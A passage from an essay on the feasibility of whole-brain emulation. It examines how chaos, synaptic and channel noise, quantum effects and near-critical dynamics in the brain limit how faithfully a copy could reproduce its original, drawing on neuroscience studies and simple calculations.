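The networks described so far received constant input or none, whereas a waking brain receives a changing stream of sights, sounds and touches. Rajan and colleagues fed an oscillating input to a chaotic network of 1,000 neurons with g = 1.5. A weak input at four cycles a second added a rhythm on top of the chaos. When they made it five times as strong, the chaos disappeared and every neuron followed the rhythm. Under that input, two copies of the network that started in slightly different states would converge. The stronger input removed all the chaos only at frequencies between about three and seven cycles a second.

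Other models show limits to this effect. Takasu and Aoyagi (2023), in *Suppression of chaos in a partially driven recurrent neural network*, found that if the input reaches too small a fraction of the neurons, it can't suppress the chaos however strong it is. *Input correlations impede suppression of chaos and learning in balanced rate networks* (2022) reports that an input shared by all the neurons has to be much stronger in balanced networks, because inhibition cancels much of it. Suppression can also be partial. In *Chaos and reliability in balanced spiking networks with temporal drive* (2012), networks with a clearly positive λ still had periods when single neurons fired at precisely the same moments on every run. Similarly, Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, found that weak sensory input briefly restored reliable spike times in a detailed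 model of rat cortex.

Neurons in living animals can also fire very precisely. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, recorded from mice that were feeling objects with their whiskers. More than 70% of the spikes came within millisecond-scale windows after a touch. The number of spikes per touch often varied as little as is theoretically possible.

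If an emulation received the same sensory input as its original, activity in its sensory areas might therefore stay close to the original's. Chaos probably matters more during daydreaming or planning, when the brain generates more of its own activity. The emulation would also soon receive different input, since it would have a different body and live somewhere else.

### One extra spike in a rat, fourteen neurons in a mouse

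London, Roth and colleagues (2010) made the best-known measurement of how a living brain amplifies small disturbances, reported in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*. They recorded the voltage inside single neurons in rats' barrel cortex, which processes touch from the whiskers, and calculated that one added spike in one neuron causes about 28 additional spikes among the neurons it connects to. If a neuron has 1,500 targets, each needs only about a 2% chance of firing an extra spike to produce this effect. They also recorded from inside and outside neurons at the same time, and found that a single spike detectably raised the firing rate of the surrounding network.

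If each of the 28 spikes caused 28 more, there would be about 22,000 extra spikes after three rounds, and the rat would soon have a seizure. This doesn't happen every time a neuron fires, presumably because inhibition quickly cancels the extra spikes, as it did when Monteforte and Wolf deleted a spike from their model. But the cancellation doesn't necessarily restore the original pattern of spikes.

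London and colleagues calculated that this amplification makes a neuron's voltage vary by about 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts. This variation is noise, unrelated to the stimulus, and carries no information. They saw two ways a brain could still compute reliably. It could use a rate code, in which the number of spikes neurons fire over a period carries the information and their exact timing doesn't matter. Or it could rely on large, fast jumps in voltage, such as a volley of synchronised spikes would produce, which would stand out from the noise. They found very few such jumps in their recordings, so they concluded that the cortex probably relies mainly on a rate code.

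This helps the case for emulation, because a copy loses little by getting spike times wrong if the brain doesn't use them. Hires and colleagues found spikes that were precise to the millisecond, which suggests that spike times matter in some places. But those spikes were responses to touch, and a copy that felt the same touch could also produce them at the right moments.

Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues (2020), in *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, measured how large a disturbance has to be before an animal notices it. They point out that most earlier work on how small disturbances spread, including the rat study, used animals under anaesthesia, which alters how the cortex works. They used awake mice and gave neurons in the barrel cortex a light-sensitive protein, so that a laser could make chosen neurons fire about ten spikes each. They trained the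 mice to lick a spout for sugar water whenever this happened. In 11 sessions with six mice, the mice began to notice when about 14 neurons fired, or some 140 spikes in all, and were close to their best performance by about 37 neurons. As the laser activated more neurons, more of the neighbouring neurons went quiet, which kept the overall balance of activity about normal.

A stray spike in an emulation would therefore usually have no immediate effect on behaviour. The limit is not fixed, though, since the mice improved with practice, and in earlier experiments animals could sometimes report strong stimulation of a single neuron. *Columnar Lesions in Barrel Cortex Persistently Degrade Object Location Discrimination Performance* mentions work in which activating a handful of neurons in the visual cortex disrupted mice's ability to tell vertical stripes from horizontal ones. The difference made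 by a stray spike could also grow quickly. If differences grew e-fold every 10 ms, a difference of one spike would become a difference of 140 spikes in about 50 ms.

Behaviour is probably better protected by the way the differences partly cancel out. The laser added all its spikes at once in a small patch of cortex, but when two runs of a network diverge, some neurons fire extra spikes and others miss some. A brain area that adds up the activity of thousands of neurons may therefore receive almost the same total in both runs. If 10,000 neurons fluctuate independently, their average fluctuates only a hundredth as much as a single neuron does. In *Causal Inference and Explaining Away in a Spiking Network*, a little noise noticeably shifted the spike times in a model network that infers the causes of its inputs, but the network's answers stayed almost exactly as accurate. Thirty times as much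 noise changed the whole pattern of activity but made the answers only modestly worse.

Averaging helps least when someone is close to undecided. A small difference can then decide which of two flats a person rents, but it won't make an honest person steal.

### The argument that chaos makes emulation impossible

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) argues that chaos makes emulation harder and perhaps impossible. The basic argument has three steps.

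1. At least some of the brain's activity is chaotic.
2. Every copy starts with small errors, so its activity soon departs from the original's.
3. A copy whose activity departs from the original's is not a faithful emulation.

The first step is probably true of some parts of the brain some of the time. The retina's response to a flashing light is among the clearest examples in AI Impacts' review. At up to nine flashes a second, each flash produces the same pattern of firing. Above nine, the pattern repeats only every second flash, above twelve only every fourth, and above fifteen the response is chaotic. This series of doublings is a textbook route into chaos. The evidence for chaos at the scale of the whole brain is disputed, because complicated chaos is hard to distinguish from noise in scalp recordings.

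The second step follows wherever the brain is chaotic and its input doesn't suppress the chaos. AI Impacts estimates that even the most accurate copy physically possible would stop matching the original within a second. Even without chaos, random failures at synapses would make the copy diverge from the original.

The argument fails at the third step, because even an exact living duplicate would not pass that test. People also survive much bigger interruptions to their brain activity. In some heart operations, surgeons cool the patient until the brain's electrical activity stops. Most patients wake up with their memories and character, although the exact sequence of spikes under way before the operation is lost.

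AI Impacts also makes a more ambitious version of the argument, about scale separation. If there is chaos at every scale, tiny uncertainties about atoms could grow into uncertainties about proteins, then neurons, and finally behaviour. AI Impacts infers that fine details can average out only at a scale that is not chaotic.

Chaos alone doesn't determine whether a brain has a level below which details stop mattering. The molecules in a box of gas collide chaotically, and nobody can predict where any of them will be a microsecond from now, but the pressure on the walls is steady and easy to calculate. Chaotic details can average out very well as long as their statistics are stable. This averaging doesn't always work, for example in turbulent fluids.

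### Weather and climate

A model of a chaotic system can get the statistics right even when it gets individual events wrong. A climate model run for a simulated century produces storms that never happened, but a good one produces about the right number of storms in the right places and seasons. Likewise, an emulated person could say things the original never said and still be just as kind, stubborn or funny.

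AI Impacts draws a less hopeful lesson from the weather. Beyond a certain horizon, historical averages predict the weather better than a detailed model of the atmosphere does, so a friend's hunches might predict somebody's behaviour better than a simulation of their brain. That may be right if the aim is to predict what the person will do on a particular day. But an emulation built for safety has to make decisions as the person might have made them, even if the biological original would have decided differently that day.

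The Transmitter's *Is the brain uncontrollable like the weather*, an essay with replies from researchers, compares the brain to the Lorenz system, a simple model of air currents that is the standard example of chaos. Three variables describe the system's state, and three fixed numbers, or parameters, determine how it changes. Nobody can predict the state far into the future, but it always stays within a region that makes up a tiny fraction of the possible states. An error in the starting state changes the system's path through this region but not the region itself.

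The voltages in a brain at the moment of scanning are part of its state, while the strengths of its synapses act as parameters over short periods. In a chaotic brain, the overall pattern of activity soon stops depending on the exact starting voltages, so errors in them may do no lasting harm, but errors in the synaptic strengths persist.

### When the statistics change too

An error in a parameter can change a system's overall pattern of behavior as well as its exact path. The Lorenz system stays chaotic at its usual settings, but it eventually comes to rest if the parameter ρ is lowered from 28 to 20. In the 1988 network, activity dies out at a coupling strength of g = 0.95 and stays chaotic at 1.05, so an error of about 10% could produce a different kind of activity. If a brain operates near such a boundary, even smaller parameter errors might have large effects on its emulation.

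Other errors barely change the ordinary statistics. When Engelken and colleagues made their neurons' spikes more abrupt, firing rates and the irregularity of firing hardly changed, but the attractor dimension, which measures how many independent directions the network's activity explores, fell by orders of magnitude. This drop didn't show up in the correlations between pairs of neurons, which researchers often use to estimate the dimension. It is encouraging that firing statistics can stay nearly the same when a parameter is badly wrong, but it also means a copy could match every firing rate and pairwise correlation in a recording and still work quite differently.

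AI Impacts also notes that brain activity often switches between regimes with different statistics, and that small initial differences can determine which regime it enters. A copy could then fall into a long depression that the original avoided. That would be bad luck if the original had been just as likely to become depressed, but a copying error if the emulation had made depression more likely.

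In the 1960s and 1970s, Dmitri Anosov and Rufus Bowen showed that certain chaotic systems have a property called shadowing: a simulation that makes a tiny error at every step still stays close to some true path of the system, one that began from a slightly different state. If shadowing held for brains, an emulation with small numerical errors would always be doing something the original could have done.

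The theorem requires a system in which differences between nearby states consistently grow or shrink in every direction except the direction of motion. Nobody has shown that brains meet this condition, and there are reasons to doubt it. In Engelken and colleagues' networks, differences grow in short bursts and sometimes shrink in between. In Monteforte and Wolf's networks, a nudge just above a threshold size sends the network down an entirely different path. Shadowing also deals with small errors in following the right equations, so it doesn't generally protect an emulation whose equations are substantially wrong.

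Even where shadowing holds, a simulation may follow a true path that is very unusual. One example is the rule "double the number and drop any whole part", applied repeatedly to a number between 0 and 1. From almost any starting point, the exact result wanders chaotically over the whole range forever. An ordinary computer stores the number as a limited string of binary digits, and each doubling moves the string one place to the left and fills the gap with a zero. After 50 or 60 steps, usually only zeros are left, and the simulation stays at 0. Every step was exactly right for the stored number, so the simulation followed a true path, but the result is completely misleading about how the system normally behaves.

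Learning causes a different difficulty. The comparison with climate assumes that the rules stay fixed while the weather changes, but a brain's activity gradually changes the synapses that shape its later activity. Suppose two copies start from the same saved state and go to the same party. Because of a chance difference of a few spikes, one makes a joke to a stranger and the other says nothing. The first copy gains a friend and changes career on the friend's advice. Ten years later it holds different political opinions from the second copy, and the differences between them are stored in millions of synapses.

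This isn't a copying error either, since the original could have gone either way at the party. Two copies that diverge over a long period can both still be faithful under Brunet's definition, which is the probability of each response given the person's history and situation, because they no longer share a history. But testers can't keep treating them as interchangeable, because a test that one copy passes after ten years is weaker evidence about the other than it would have been at the start.

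## Whether the brain's randomness has to be copied

A faithful copy doesn't have to repeat the chance events in the original's neurons and synapses, which neuroscientists call intrinsic noise. It is less clear whether the copy needs some randomness of its own, and whether noise makes a brain easier to copy by hiding small errors in the copy.

### Where the noise comes from

When a spike reaches the end of an axon, calcium flows in through channels in the membrane. The calcium can make a vesicle, a packet of transmitter, fuse with the membrane and empty into the gap between the cells. So few molecules take part at each synapse that their random movements don't average out, and often no vesicle fuses. Nolte and colleagues cite a release probability of about 50% for connections between large layer 5 neurons, measured in slices of cortex, and an estimate of about 10% for the same connections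 in a living animal.

The probability of release differs between connections. *Loose coupling between Ca2+ channels and release sensors* (2026) gives a median of 0.50 for each release site in prefrontal cortex and 0.66 in the cortex that processes touch. *Synaptotagmin 7 Sculpts Short-Term Plasticity at a High Probability Synapse* (2024) reports 0.78 for another cortical connection. The probability also changes from one spike to the next. *Incomplete synaptic vesicle priming functionally disconnects CA1 pyramidal cells* (2026) describes 45 release points on the axon of one cell in a mouse's hippocampus. The first spike in a series produced detectable release at 15 of them, and 23 of the other 30 released transmitter on later spikes.

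Even a successful release varies in its effect, because vesicles contain different amounts of transmitter and the receptors on the other side respond partly by chance (Rusakov, Savtchenko and Latham, 2020, *Noisy Synaptic Conductance*). Synapses also sometimes release a vesicle when no spike has arrived.

Ion channels, the proteins that let electric charge through a neuron's membrane, are another source of noise. They open and close at random, with probabilities that often depend on the voltage. A large group of channels behaves fairly predictably, but its remaining fluctuations can affect whether a spike starts, when it occurs and how it travels, as *Patterned Brain Stimulation* (2013) notes. *A consensus layer V pyramidal neuron can sustain interpulse-interval coding* (2017) ranks channel noise second to synaptic noise. But in the experiments in *Spike Timing and Reliability in Cortical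 Pyramidal Neurons* (2007), channel noise accounted for about half of the loss of precision in spike times when the neurons received noisy input.

### The same starting state, run twice

A computer can simulate the same second of activity in a model of brain tissue twice. Nolte and colleagues did this with their model of a small piece of rat cortex, which has 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses. Each synapse released transmitter at random, with a probability that depended on its recent activity, and needed time to recover after a release. They set the amount of randomness to match laboratory recordings.

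They let the model run, saved its complete state, and resumed it twice from that state. The two runs differed only in their random seeds, the numbers that determine which sequence of chance events the computer generates, so both were equally valid continuations of the same past. They repeated this from 40 saved states.

Within 20 milliseconds, the voltages in the two runs were more than half as far apart as in two unrelated runs. Exponential curves fitted to the first 40 ms gave a time constant of 11.5 ms for the correlation between the voltages and 22.7 ms for the distance between them. This means the extra correlation from the runs' shared past fell to about 37% of its starting value in 11.5 ms. A single exponential doesn't describe the whole decline, and a faint similarity lasted about 200 ms as measured by correlation and 400 ms as measured by distance.

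These constants are not Lyapunov exponents, because the noise kept adding new differences at millions of synapses instead of leaving one tiny difference to grow by itself.

To see what the network did without noise, they gave both runs the same random numbers and added a single spike to one neuron in one of them. The runs still diverged, though more slowly, and ended up about as far apart as before. A pulse of current so weak that it shifted most of the affected spikes by less than 0.05 ms eventually had the same effect. The network was therefore chaotic even without noise.

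They also tested noise without chaos by disconnecting the neurons and playing back to each one the spikes it had received in an earlier run. This kept a chance event in one neuron from affecting the others. The voltages still diverged quickly, but not as far. In the full model, noise starts the divergence and the network amplifies it.

Synaptic noise mattered most by far. Failed releases alone made the runs diverge about as fast as all the noise sources together, while runs with only channel noise took much longer to diverge. The model understates channel noise, since it includes random channels in only 1,137 neurons, which fire irregularly even under a steady current. But synaptic noise dominated even in those neurons. Nolte and colleagues estimate that a noise source they left out would speed up the divergence only if it made a neuron's voltage fluctuate by about a millivolt.

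Most neurons still fired a similar number of spikes over a full second in every run. A common measure of this variability is the Fano factor, the variance of the spike count divided by its mean. It is 1 if spikes occur completely at random, like clicks from a Geiger counter, and it was far below 1 for most neurons in the model.

To make the exact timing reliable as well, Nolte and colleagues fed the model spikes recorded from rats' thalamus, which relays signals from the whiskers to the cortex. These inputs made up only 7% of the connections onto neurons in layer 4, the main layer that receives them, and a smaller share in the deeper layers. Yet some neurons fired at almost the same millisecond in each of 30 runs, even though their synapses were still failing at random. Most of this reliability disappeared when neurons could no longer respond to how the others reacted to the input. The connections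 that amplify noise when the network gets no such input evidently also amplify a signal that is the same in every run.

These results come from a model of tissue from two-week-old rats. An algorithm predicted the wiring from anatomical statistics, and the model had no gap junctions or active signalling from glia. The thalamic spikes were also identical in every run, which they wouldn't be in an animal, so the model gives an upper limit on how reliable the responses could be.

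### Low noise in awake mice

Hires and colleagues recorded touch responses in layer 4 that support part of this picture. When they counted spikes over the whole few seconds in which the mouse could reach a pole with its whisker, the Fano factor averaged 6.57, which looks extremely noisy. It fell to 0.73 when they counted only spikes in 10 ms windows around the response to each touch, and to 0.54 when they compared only touches of similar speed and force.

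Much of the apparent noise had come from the mouse, which touched the pole a different number of times and in different ways on each trial. Modellers who relied on the first figure would have given the copy a lot of randomness where the original was responding to touch. This mistake would be easier to make deeper in the brain. In layer 5, only about 24% of spikes were tied to touches, and Hires and colleagues suspect that much of the remaining irregularity reflects unrecorded input from other areas. An emulation that replaced such signals with random numbers would lose information that the brain used.

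A neuron with a low Fano factor can still be unpredictable. Suppose a neuron fires once after half of all touches, at random, and otherwise stays silent. Its mean count is 0.5 and its variance is 0.25, so its Fano factor is 0.5, the lowest possible for that mean. Yet no method could predict its responses better than a coin toss. The mouse recordings are therefore compatible with unreliable synapses. A faithful copy of such a neuron would have to fire after half of the touches, but they wouldn't have to be the same touches.

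### Which errors noise can hide

A copy could be less precise under the standard Sandberg and Bostrom suggested, which requires only that errors in a model or its parameters be smaller than the brain's own noise.

A simple calculation shows where this works. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 active inputs of equal strength, and each releases transmitter with probability p = 0.1. On average 100 of them release. The relative variation in the total, for n independent inputs, is

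√((1 − p)/(np)) = √(0.9/100) ≈ 9.5%.

Now suppose the emulation makes every synapse 1% too strong. The neuron's total input is then 1% too high, but chance moves it up or down by 9.5% at any moment, so nobody could detect the error from a single moment's input.

Averaging reduces the noise but not the bias. Over 10,000 independent moments, the variation in the average falls by a factor of √10,000 = 100, to about 0.095%, so the 1% bias is more than ten times as large as the noise. At ten independent moments a second, collecting them would take less than 17 minutes. An observer who could average over 10,000 similar neurons with independent noise would see the bias in a single moment.

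The bias can also affect behaviour well before anybody measures it. Suppose the neuron fires whenever its input equals at least 110 average releases. Chance alone brings the input that high about 16% of the time. If each release has 1% more effect, 109 releases are enough, and the neuron fires about 18% of the time, roughly one seventh more often. The noise doesn't cancel this bias, although real neurons can adjust their excitability to compensate for some changes like this, and a small bias need not change anyone's character.

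Noise therefore makes brief errors tolerable, such as a wrong voltage at the moment of scanning, but not lasting ones, such as a wrong synaptic strength. Sandberg and Bostrom's standard is too lenient for parameters, because a parameter error has to be small compared with the noise that remains after averaging, not the noise at a single moment.

Independent errors matter much less. If each of the 1,000 strengths were off by about 10%, the total would typically be off by only about 0.3%. Modellers would therefore have to measure the average strength of each class much more precisely than the strength of any single synapse.

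Brains seem to do this kind of averaging themselves. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) looked in rat hippocampus for places where one axon made two synapses on the same branch of another neuron. Both synapses in a pair have received the same spikes, and the same causes should have made them grow or shrink. Across 17 pairs, the sizes in a pair typically varied by only about 8.3% of their average, while synapse size in the tissue ranged over a factor of 60. When one axon contacted two different neurons, the variation was 39%.

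This close match is surprising if each synapse fails to respond to most of the spikes it receives. Bartol and colleagues used the formula above to calculate how many spikes a synapse would have to average over to reach a precision of 8.3%. At a release probability of 0.1, it would need 1,306 spikes, which would take nearly 22 minutes at one spike a second. Other sources of variability would make it take longer. They inferred this averaging from the sizes of preserved synapses and did not observe it directly. *A stochastic model of hippocampal synaptic plasticity* (2023) proposes a mechanism in which slow chemical signals inside the synapse smooth out the fast random ones. If synapses do average this way, a lasting bias in the emulation could affect what its synapses learn, even if the bias is far too small to show in any single response.

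### When noise does useful work

An emulation could leave the noise out by having each synapse release a tenth of a vesicle every time, instead of a whole vesicle one time in ten. Modellers often make this simplification, which keeps the average input the same. But the neuron in the example, with an average input of 100 and a threshold of 110, would then never fire, because only chance variation takes its input over the threshold.

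Rusakov and colleagues show the same effect in a model neuron with 50 unreliable synapses and an input just too weak to make it fire regularly. A variation of only 5% in the synapses' electrical effect made the neuron respond fairly reliably. They note that modern theories, like the theory of the balanced state, place most neurons just below the point of regular firing. Noise also makes a neuron's response less abrupt, so the neuron can signal a wider range of input strengths.

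More noise isn't always better. When an input is already strong enough to make the neuron fire, noise loses information, and lowering the neuron's threshold often helps a weak signal more than adding noise does. Rusakov and colleagues think synapses may be unreliable largely to save energy, because neurons can pass on only a small part of the information they receive. They cite earlier theoretical work that found synapses transmit the most information per release when the release probability is between 0.2 and 0.8.

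A computer doesn't need to save transmitter, but the rest of the brain has adapted to its noise, so neurons in a copy without that noise would have the wrong thresholds for their inputs. The amount of noise is also a parameter, and getting it wrong would cause a lasting error.

The amount of randomness also varies. In Nolte and colleagues' model, the reliability of spike times depended strongly on the level of calcium outside the cells, which changes the balance between excitation and inhibition. They suggest that neuromodulators could adjust reliability in a similar way. The efficiency of some synapses in the retina varies with the time of day, according to *Diurnal changes in the efficiency of information transmission at a sensory synapse* (2022). An emulation would need rules for how randomness changes with the brain's state, since the right amount for an alert person might be wrong when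 that person is half asleep.

### Pseudo-random numbers and Shores's objection

Computers usually produce pseudo-random numbers with a fixed formula, starting from a seed. The sequence eventually repeats, but an emulation need not run long enough to reach that point. If each of 10¹⁵ synapses used ten random numbers a second for a century, the emulation would need about 3 × 10²⁵ of them. A generator that stores 128 bits can produce up to about 3 × 10³⁸ before repeating. Sandberg and Bostrom add that anyone who distrusts pseudo-random numbers could attach a device that generates random numbers from a physical process.

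One practical advantage of pseudo-random numbers is that testers could replay an emulation's decision exactly by using the same seed, starting state and input. They could also rerun the decision with different seeds to find out how often the copy would have decided differently, which nobody can do with the original brain. Repeated runs with the same seed, starting state and input would count as only one trial, because their results would be identical.

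The philosopher Corry Shores doubts that artificial noise is good enough. Shores (2011), in *Misbehaving Machines*, notes that many quantities in the brain are analogue (they vary continuously), while digital computers store numbers in steps. Sandberg and Bostrom had answered this worry by saying that the steps can be made smaller than the brain's noise. Shores uses their reply to make what he calls an "argument for noise". He cites work on artificial neural networks in which analogue noise helped learning by letting the network try new connection strengths, and concludes that an emulation may need the brain's continuous variation.

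Noise can help a network learn, but it doesn't have to be analogue. Programmers routinely train neural networks on digital computers using pseudo-random noise. A digital computer can also represent voltage very finely. If it divides a neuron's range of about 100 millivolts into 2¹⁶ steps, each step is about 1.5 microvolts, while the background noise in typical recordings of brain activity is tens of microvolts. Rounding could still cause a lasting error if it always went in the same direction or repeatedly erased very small changes in a synapse, but storing the numbers with more digits makes such errors much smaller.

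His other objection is about the kind of randomness. Some studies have found that fluctuations in the brain resemble 1/f noise, in which slow variations are larger than fast ones. Shores connects this with what the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot called wild randomness, in which extreme events are far more common than a bell curve predicts and one event can affect others much later. If the brain's randomness is wild in this sense, independent coin tosses at each synapse would imitate it poorly.

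A computer can generate noise with long memory and extreme events, so these features don't rule out an emulation. Some of the pattern might also emerge from the interactions between simulated neurons. Measuring the brain's noise is harder. If a surge of activity occurs once a year, a week of recordings will probably miss it, and the modellers won't know how often to include it.

Shores also asks what it would mean to copy a slot machine faithfully. The copy could give exactly the same results as the original, or it could produce unpredictable results of its own. For safety, the second kind is good enough if its odds closely match the original's. The match has to be close because a machine that pays out 1% too much looks normal to one player but loses the casino money all year. Shores worries that wild randomness could make the copy diverge so far from the original that it becomes a different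 person. If the brain is that unstable, the original's own character also depends on chance, and choosing a trustworthy person to copy would be less reassuring than it sounds.

### Quantum effects

A more radical claim is that the brain computes with quantum effects that an ordinary computer can't practically reproduce. The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff are its best-known advocates. Hameroff's proposal involves microtubules, thin protein tubes that help give cells their shape.

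A quantum computer relies on superpositions, in which its parts are in a combination of several states at once. Contact with the surroundings destroys superpositions, a process called decoherence, which should happen quickly in the brain because it is warm, wet and crowded. Sandberg and Bostrom cite calculations that the physicist Max Tegmark published in 2000, in which superpositions of ions and microtubules in neurons last between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹³ seconds. Neural activity takes about a thousandth of a second, some ten billion times as long as even the longest-lived of these superpositions, so they would disappear too soon to affect it. Supporters of quantum theories of the brain replied that it might have ways to protect superpositions for longer.

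If they were right, emulation would be much harder. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a brain has about 10¹⁶ microtubules. If each stored one quantum bit and they all worked together, no ordinary computer could simulate them, and current ideas for scanning brains would not capture their state. But in 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom knew of no evidence for quantum effects in the brain beyond those found in all chemistry, and no mental ability that seemed to need them. They rated it "very unlikely" that an emulation would require quantum computation.

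Quantum events may still contribute to the random movements of molecules in a synapse. An emulation could represent their effects like other noise, by giving each release of neurotransmitter the right probability.

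## Whether a brain near a critical point magnifies errors in the copy

Noise can hide an emulation's brief errors, but not lasting ones, such as synapses that are all slightly too strong. The harm a lasting error does depends partly on how strongly the brain amplifies its own activity.

The branching parameter, m, is the average number of spikes that each spike causes. A network is critical when m is 1, the border between bursts of activity that die out and bursts that can keep growing. Near that border, a small change in the strength of the synapses can greatly change how active the network is, so a brain close to criticality might be very hard to copy.

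### Avalanches

An avalanche is a burst of activity with silence before and after it, and its size is the number of spikes in it. We can see how size depends on m by keeping a list of the spikes whose effects have not yet played out. At each step, we cross one spike off and add the spikes it caused. The avalanche ends when the list is empty. At m = 1, each spike we cross off is replaced by one new spike on average, so the list has no tendency to grow or shrink. Most avalanches then end almost at once, but a few last a very long time, and there is no size beyond which they suddenly become rare.

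This produces a power law in which the probability of an avalanche of size s is proportional to s^(−3/2), so avalanches of 100 spikes are about 32 times as common as avalanches of 1,000. When m is below 1, the list tends to shrink, and very large avalanches are much rarer than the power law predicts.

John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz reported in 2003 that living tissue follows this pattern. They recorded from rat cortex with an 8 × 8 grid of electrodes, each measuring the local field potential, a voltage that reflects the combined activity of many nearby cells. *Wilson–Cowan Equations for Neocortical Dynamics* recounts that cultured tissue produced bursts by itself, but fresh slices stayed silent until Beggs and Plenz added drugs that act on glutamate and dopamine receptors. According to *Subsampled Directed-Percolation Models Explain Scaling Relations Experimentally Observed in the Brain*, avalanche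 sizes followed a power law with an exponent of about 3/2, and the branching parameter was 1.

### Power laws without criticality

Other researchers doubted that a power law was good evidence of criticality. Touboul and Destexhe (2009), in *Can power-law scaling and neuronal avalanches arise from stochastic dynamics?*, analysed recordings from eight electrodes in the cortex of awake cats. When they counted only large dips in voltage, avalanche sizes seemed to follow a power law, but when they also counted smaller dips, an exponential curve fitted better. They still got something close to a power law after randomly shuffling the times of the dips. *Statistical Analyses Support Power Law Distributions Found in Neuronal Avalanches* defends the original finding, reporting that in other recordings the power law disappeared after shuffling, and also after the use of drugs that disrupt communication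 between neurons.

Touboul and Destexhe (2015), in *Power-law statistics and universal scaling in the absence of criticality*, then found power laws in a simulated network that was well away from any critical point. Inhibition dominated the network, and disturbances faded within milliseconds. The exponents were 1.42 for avalanche size and 2.11 for duration, close to the 1.5 and 2 expected at criticality. However, the network failed a stricter test, which uses a third exponent relating an avalanche's average size to its duration. In a critical system, this exponent should equal (2.11 − 1)/(1.42 − 1), or 2.64, but here it was 1.50.

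The neuroscientist Keith Hengen called this relation between exponents "the only true signature of criticality" in WashU's *Brain tunes itself to criticality, maximizing information processing* (2019). But Sipling, Zhang and Di Ventra point out in *A Critical Assessment of the Brain Criticality Hypothesis* (2026) that the relation holds in any system without a characteristic scale, critical or not.

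Electrodes can also make a network look critical when it is not. In the simulations in *Sampling effects and measurement overlap can bias the inference of neuronal avalanches* (2019), electrodes that each picked up many neurons gave power laws for every kind of network except one whose neurons fired independently. Recordings of individual neurons distinguished the critical network from the others.

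### Slightly below the critical point

Researchers who record individual neurons can reach only a tiny fraction of them, so they miss most of the spikes that any one spike causes. Wilting and Priesemann (2016), in *Inferring collective dynamical states from widely unobserved systems*, showed this with a simulated network of 10,000 neurons and a true m of 0.99. The usual way to estimate m, which compares activity at one moment with activity at the next, gave 0.37 when they sampled 100 neurons and 0.02 when they sampled one.

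They solved this by measuring how quickly the correlation fades as the delay grows. Missing neurons weaken it by the same factor at every delay, so the rate of fading still gives the right m. They applied the method to the prefrontal cortex of monkeys doing a memory task, the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats and the hippocampus of rats looking for food. With time divided into steps of 4 milliseconds, roughly how long a spike takes to pass from one neuron to the next, m ranged from 0.963 to 0.998, with a median of about 0.98.

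Wilting and Priesemann (2018), in *Between perfectly critical and fully irregular*, checked the result by simulating networks to match each recording. For 18 of 21 recordings, a network with the measured m fitted the avalanche sizes better than either a nearly critical network or one whose neurons fired independently. These values of m are net of inhibition, so they don't conflict with London and colleagues' estimate that one added spike in a rat directly causes about 28 more.

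The figure of 0.98 may not apply to the whole cortex in every state. Wilting and Priesemann cite measurements from layer 4 of the visual cortex in awake mice that imply an m of about 0.72. Under anaesthesia, activity in the same area died out much more slowly, which implies a value closer to their 0.98.

### Criticality as a set point

In *Is criticality a unified set-point of brain function?* (2025), Hengen and the physicist Woodrow Shew review 143 datasets published between 2003 and 2024 and argue that development, learning and daily regulation all bring a healthy brain back towards criticality. They attribute the long dispute over criticality to a methodological choice unrelated to what the brain was doing.

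In Middlebrooks's (2025) interview *Keith Hengen and Woodrow Shew explore criticality and cognition*, Hengen compared the set point to body temperature, which the body regulates but doesn't hold at exactly one value. He accepted that the motor cortex of a rat pressing a lever for the 25,000th time doesn't look critical, but said that criticality returns when the rat walks away. He also described an experiment in which ferrets watched the same moving pattern for eight to twelve hours. The closer a ferret's visual cortex had been to criticality beforehand, the more the experience changed it. If this holds generally, an emulation that is closer to criticality than its original, or further from it, might learn at a different rate.

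In *Defining and measuring proximity to criticality based on univariate time series*, Sooter, Fontenele, Hengen, Shew and colleagues (2026) measured distance from criticality by how easily an observer could distinguish the recorded activity from that of the nearest critical model. The visual cortex of rats and mice was closest to criticality when the animals were awake and furthest from it in deep sleep. In mice, the distance measured over 60-second windows was enough to predict with 94% accuracy whether the animal was awake, in deep sleep or in REM sleep. So an emulation would have to reproduce the right distance for each state.

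Wilting and Priesemann think the brain's target is slightly below criticality, which leaves a margin of safety against seizures. Hengen and Shew don't claim that the brain is ever exactly critical, so the two sides disagree partly about how close counts as "near". The difference still matters for an emulation, because an m of 0.9999 would leave far less room for error than an m of 0.98.

Sipling and colleagues disagree more fundamentally, suggesting that power laws may arise without a critical point. Firing uses up resources such as energy and transmitter, which recover slowly. The interaction between fast spikes and slow recovery may be enough to produce power laws over a wide range of settings. In one model they cite, power laws persisted while the timescale of the resources varied more than threefold. They propose testing the idea by gradually slowing the energy supply of cultured neurons.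 This should quickly destroy the power laws if the tissue is critical, but not if their explanation is right. If it is right, modellers would have a broad range of acceptable settings to aim for.

### What a 1% error does

One input spike causes m further spikes on average, those cause m², and so on. Counting the first spike, the total is

1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m),

which is 50 at m = 0.98. If every synapse in an emulation is 1% too strong, m rises to 0.98 × 1.01 = 0.9898, and the total rises to about 98. A 1% error has nearly doubled the activity.

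| Error in synaptic strength | m | Total spikes per input spike | What happens to an extra burst of activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% too weak | 0.9702 | 34 | fades to 37% in 0.13 seconds |
| None | 0.98 | 50 | fades to 37% in 0.20 seconds |
| 1% too strong | 0.9898 | 98 | fades to 37% in 0.39 seconds |
| 2% too strong | 0.9996 | 2,500 | fades to 37% in 10 seconds |
| 3% too strong | 1.0094 | no limit | grows about tenfold every second |

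To keep activity within 10% of the right level, modellers would have to get the average synaptic strength right to within about 0.2%. Individual synapses could be much further off, since independent errors largely cancel out.

In a chaotic brain, a tiny disturbance changes which spikes occur but can leave average activity the same. Near a critical point, a small lasting error in the emulation's settings changes the average itself for as long as the emulation runs. A single stray spike does little lasting harm. At m = 0.98, it sets off a cascade of about 50 spikes on average, most of them within half a second.

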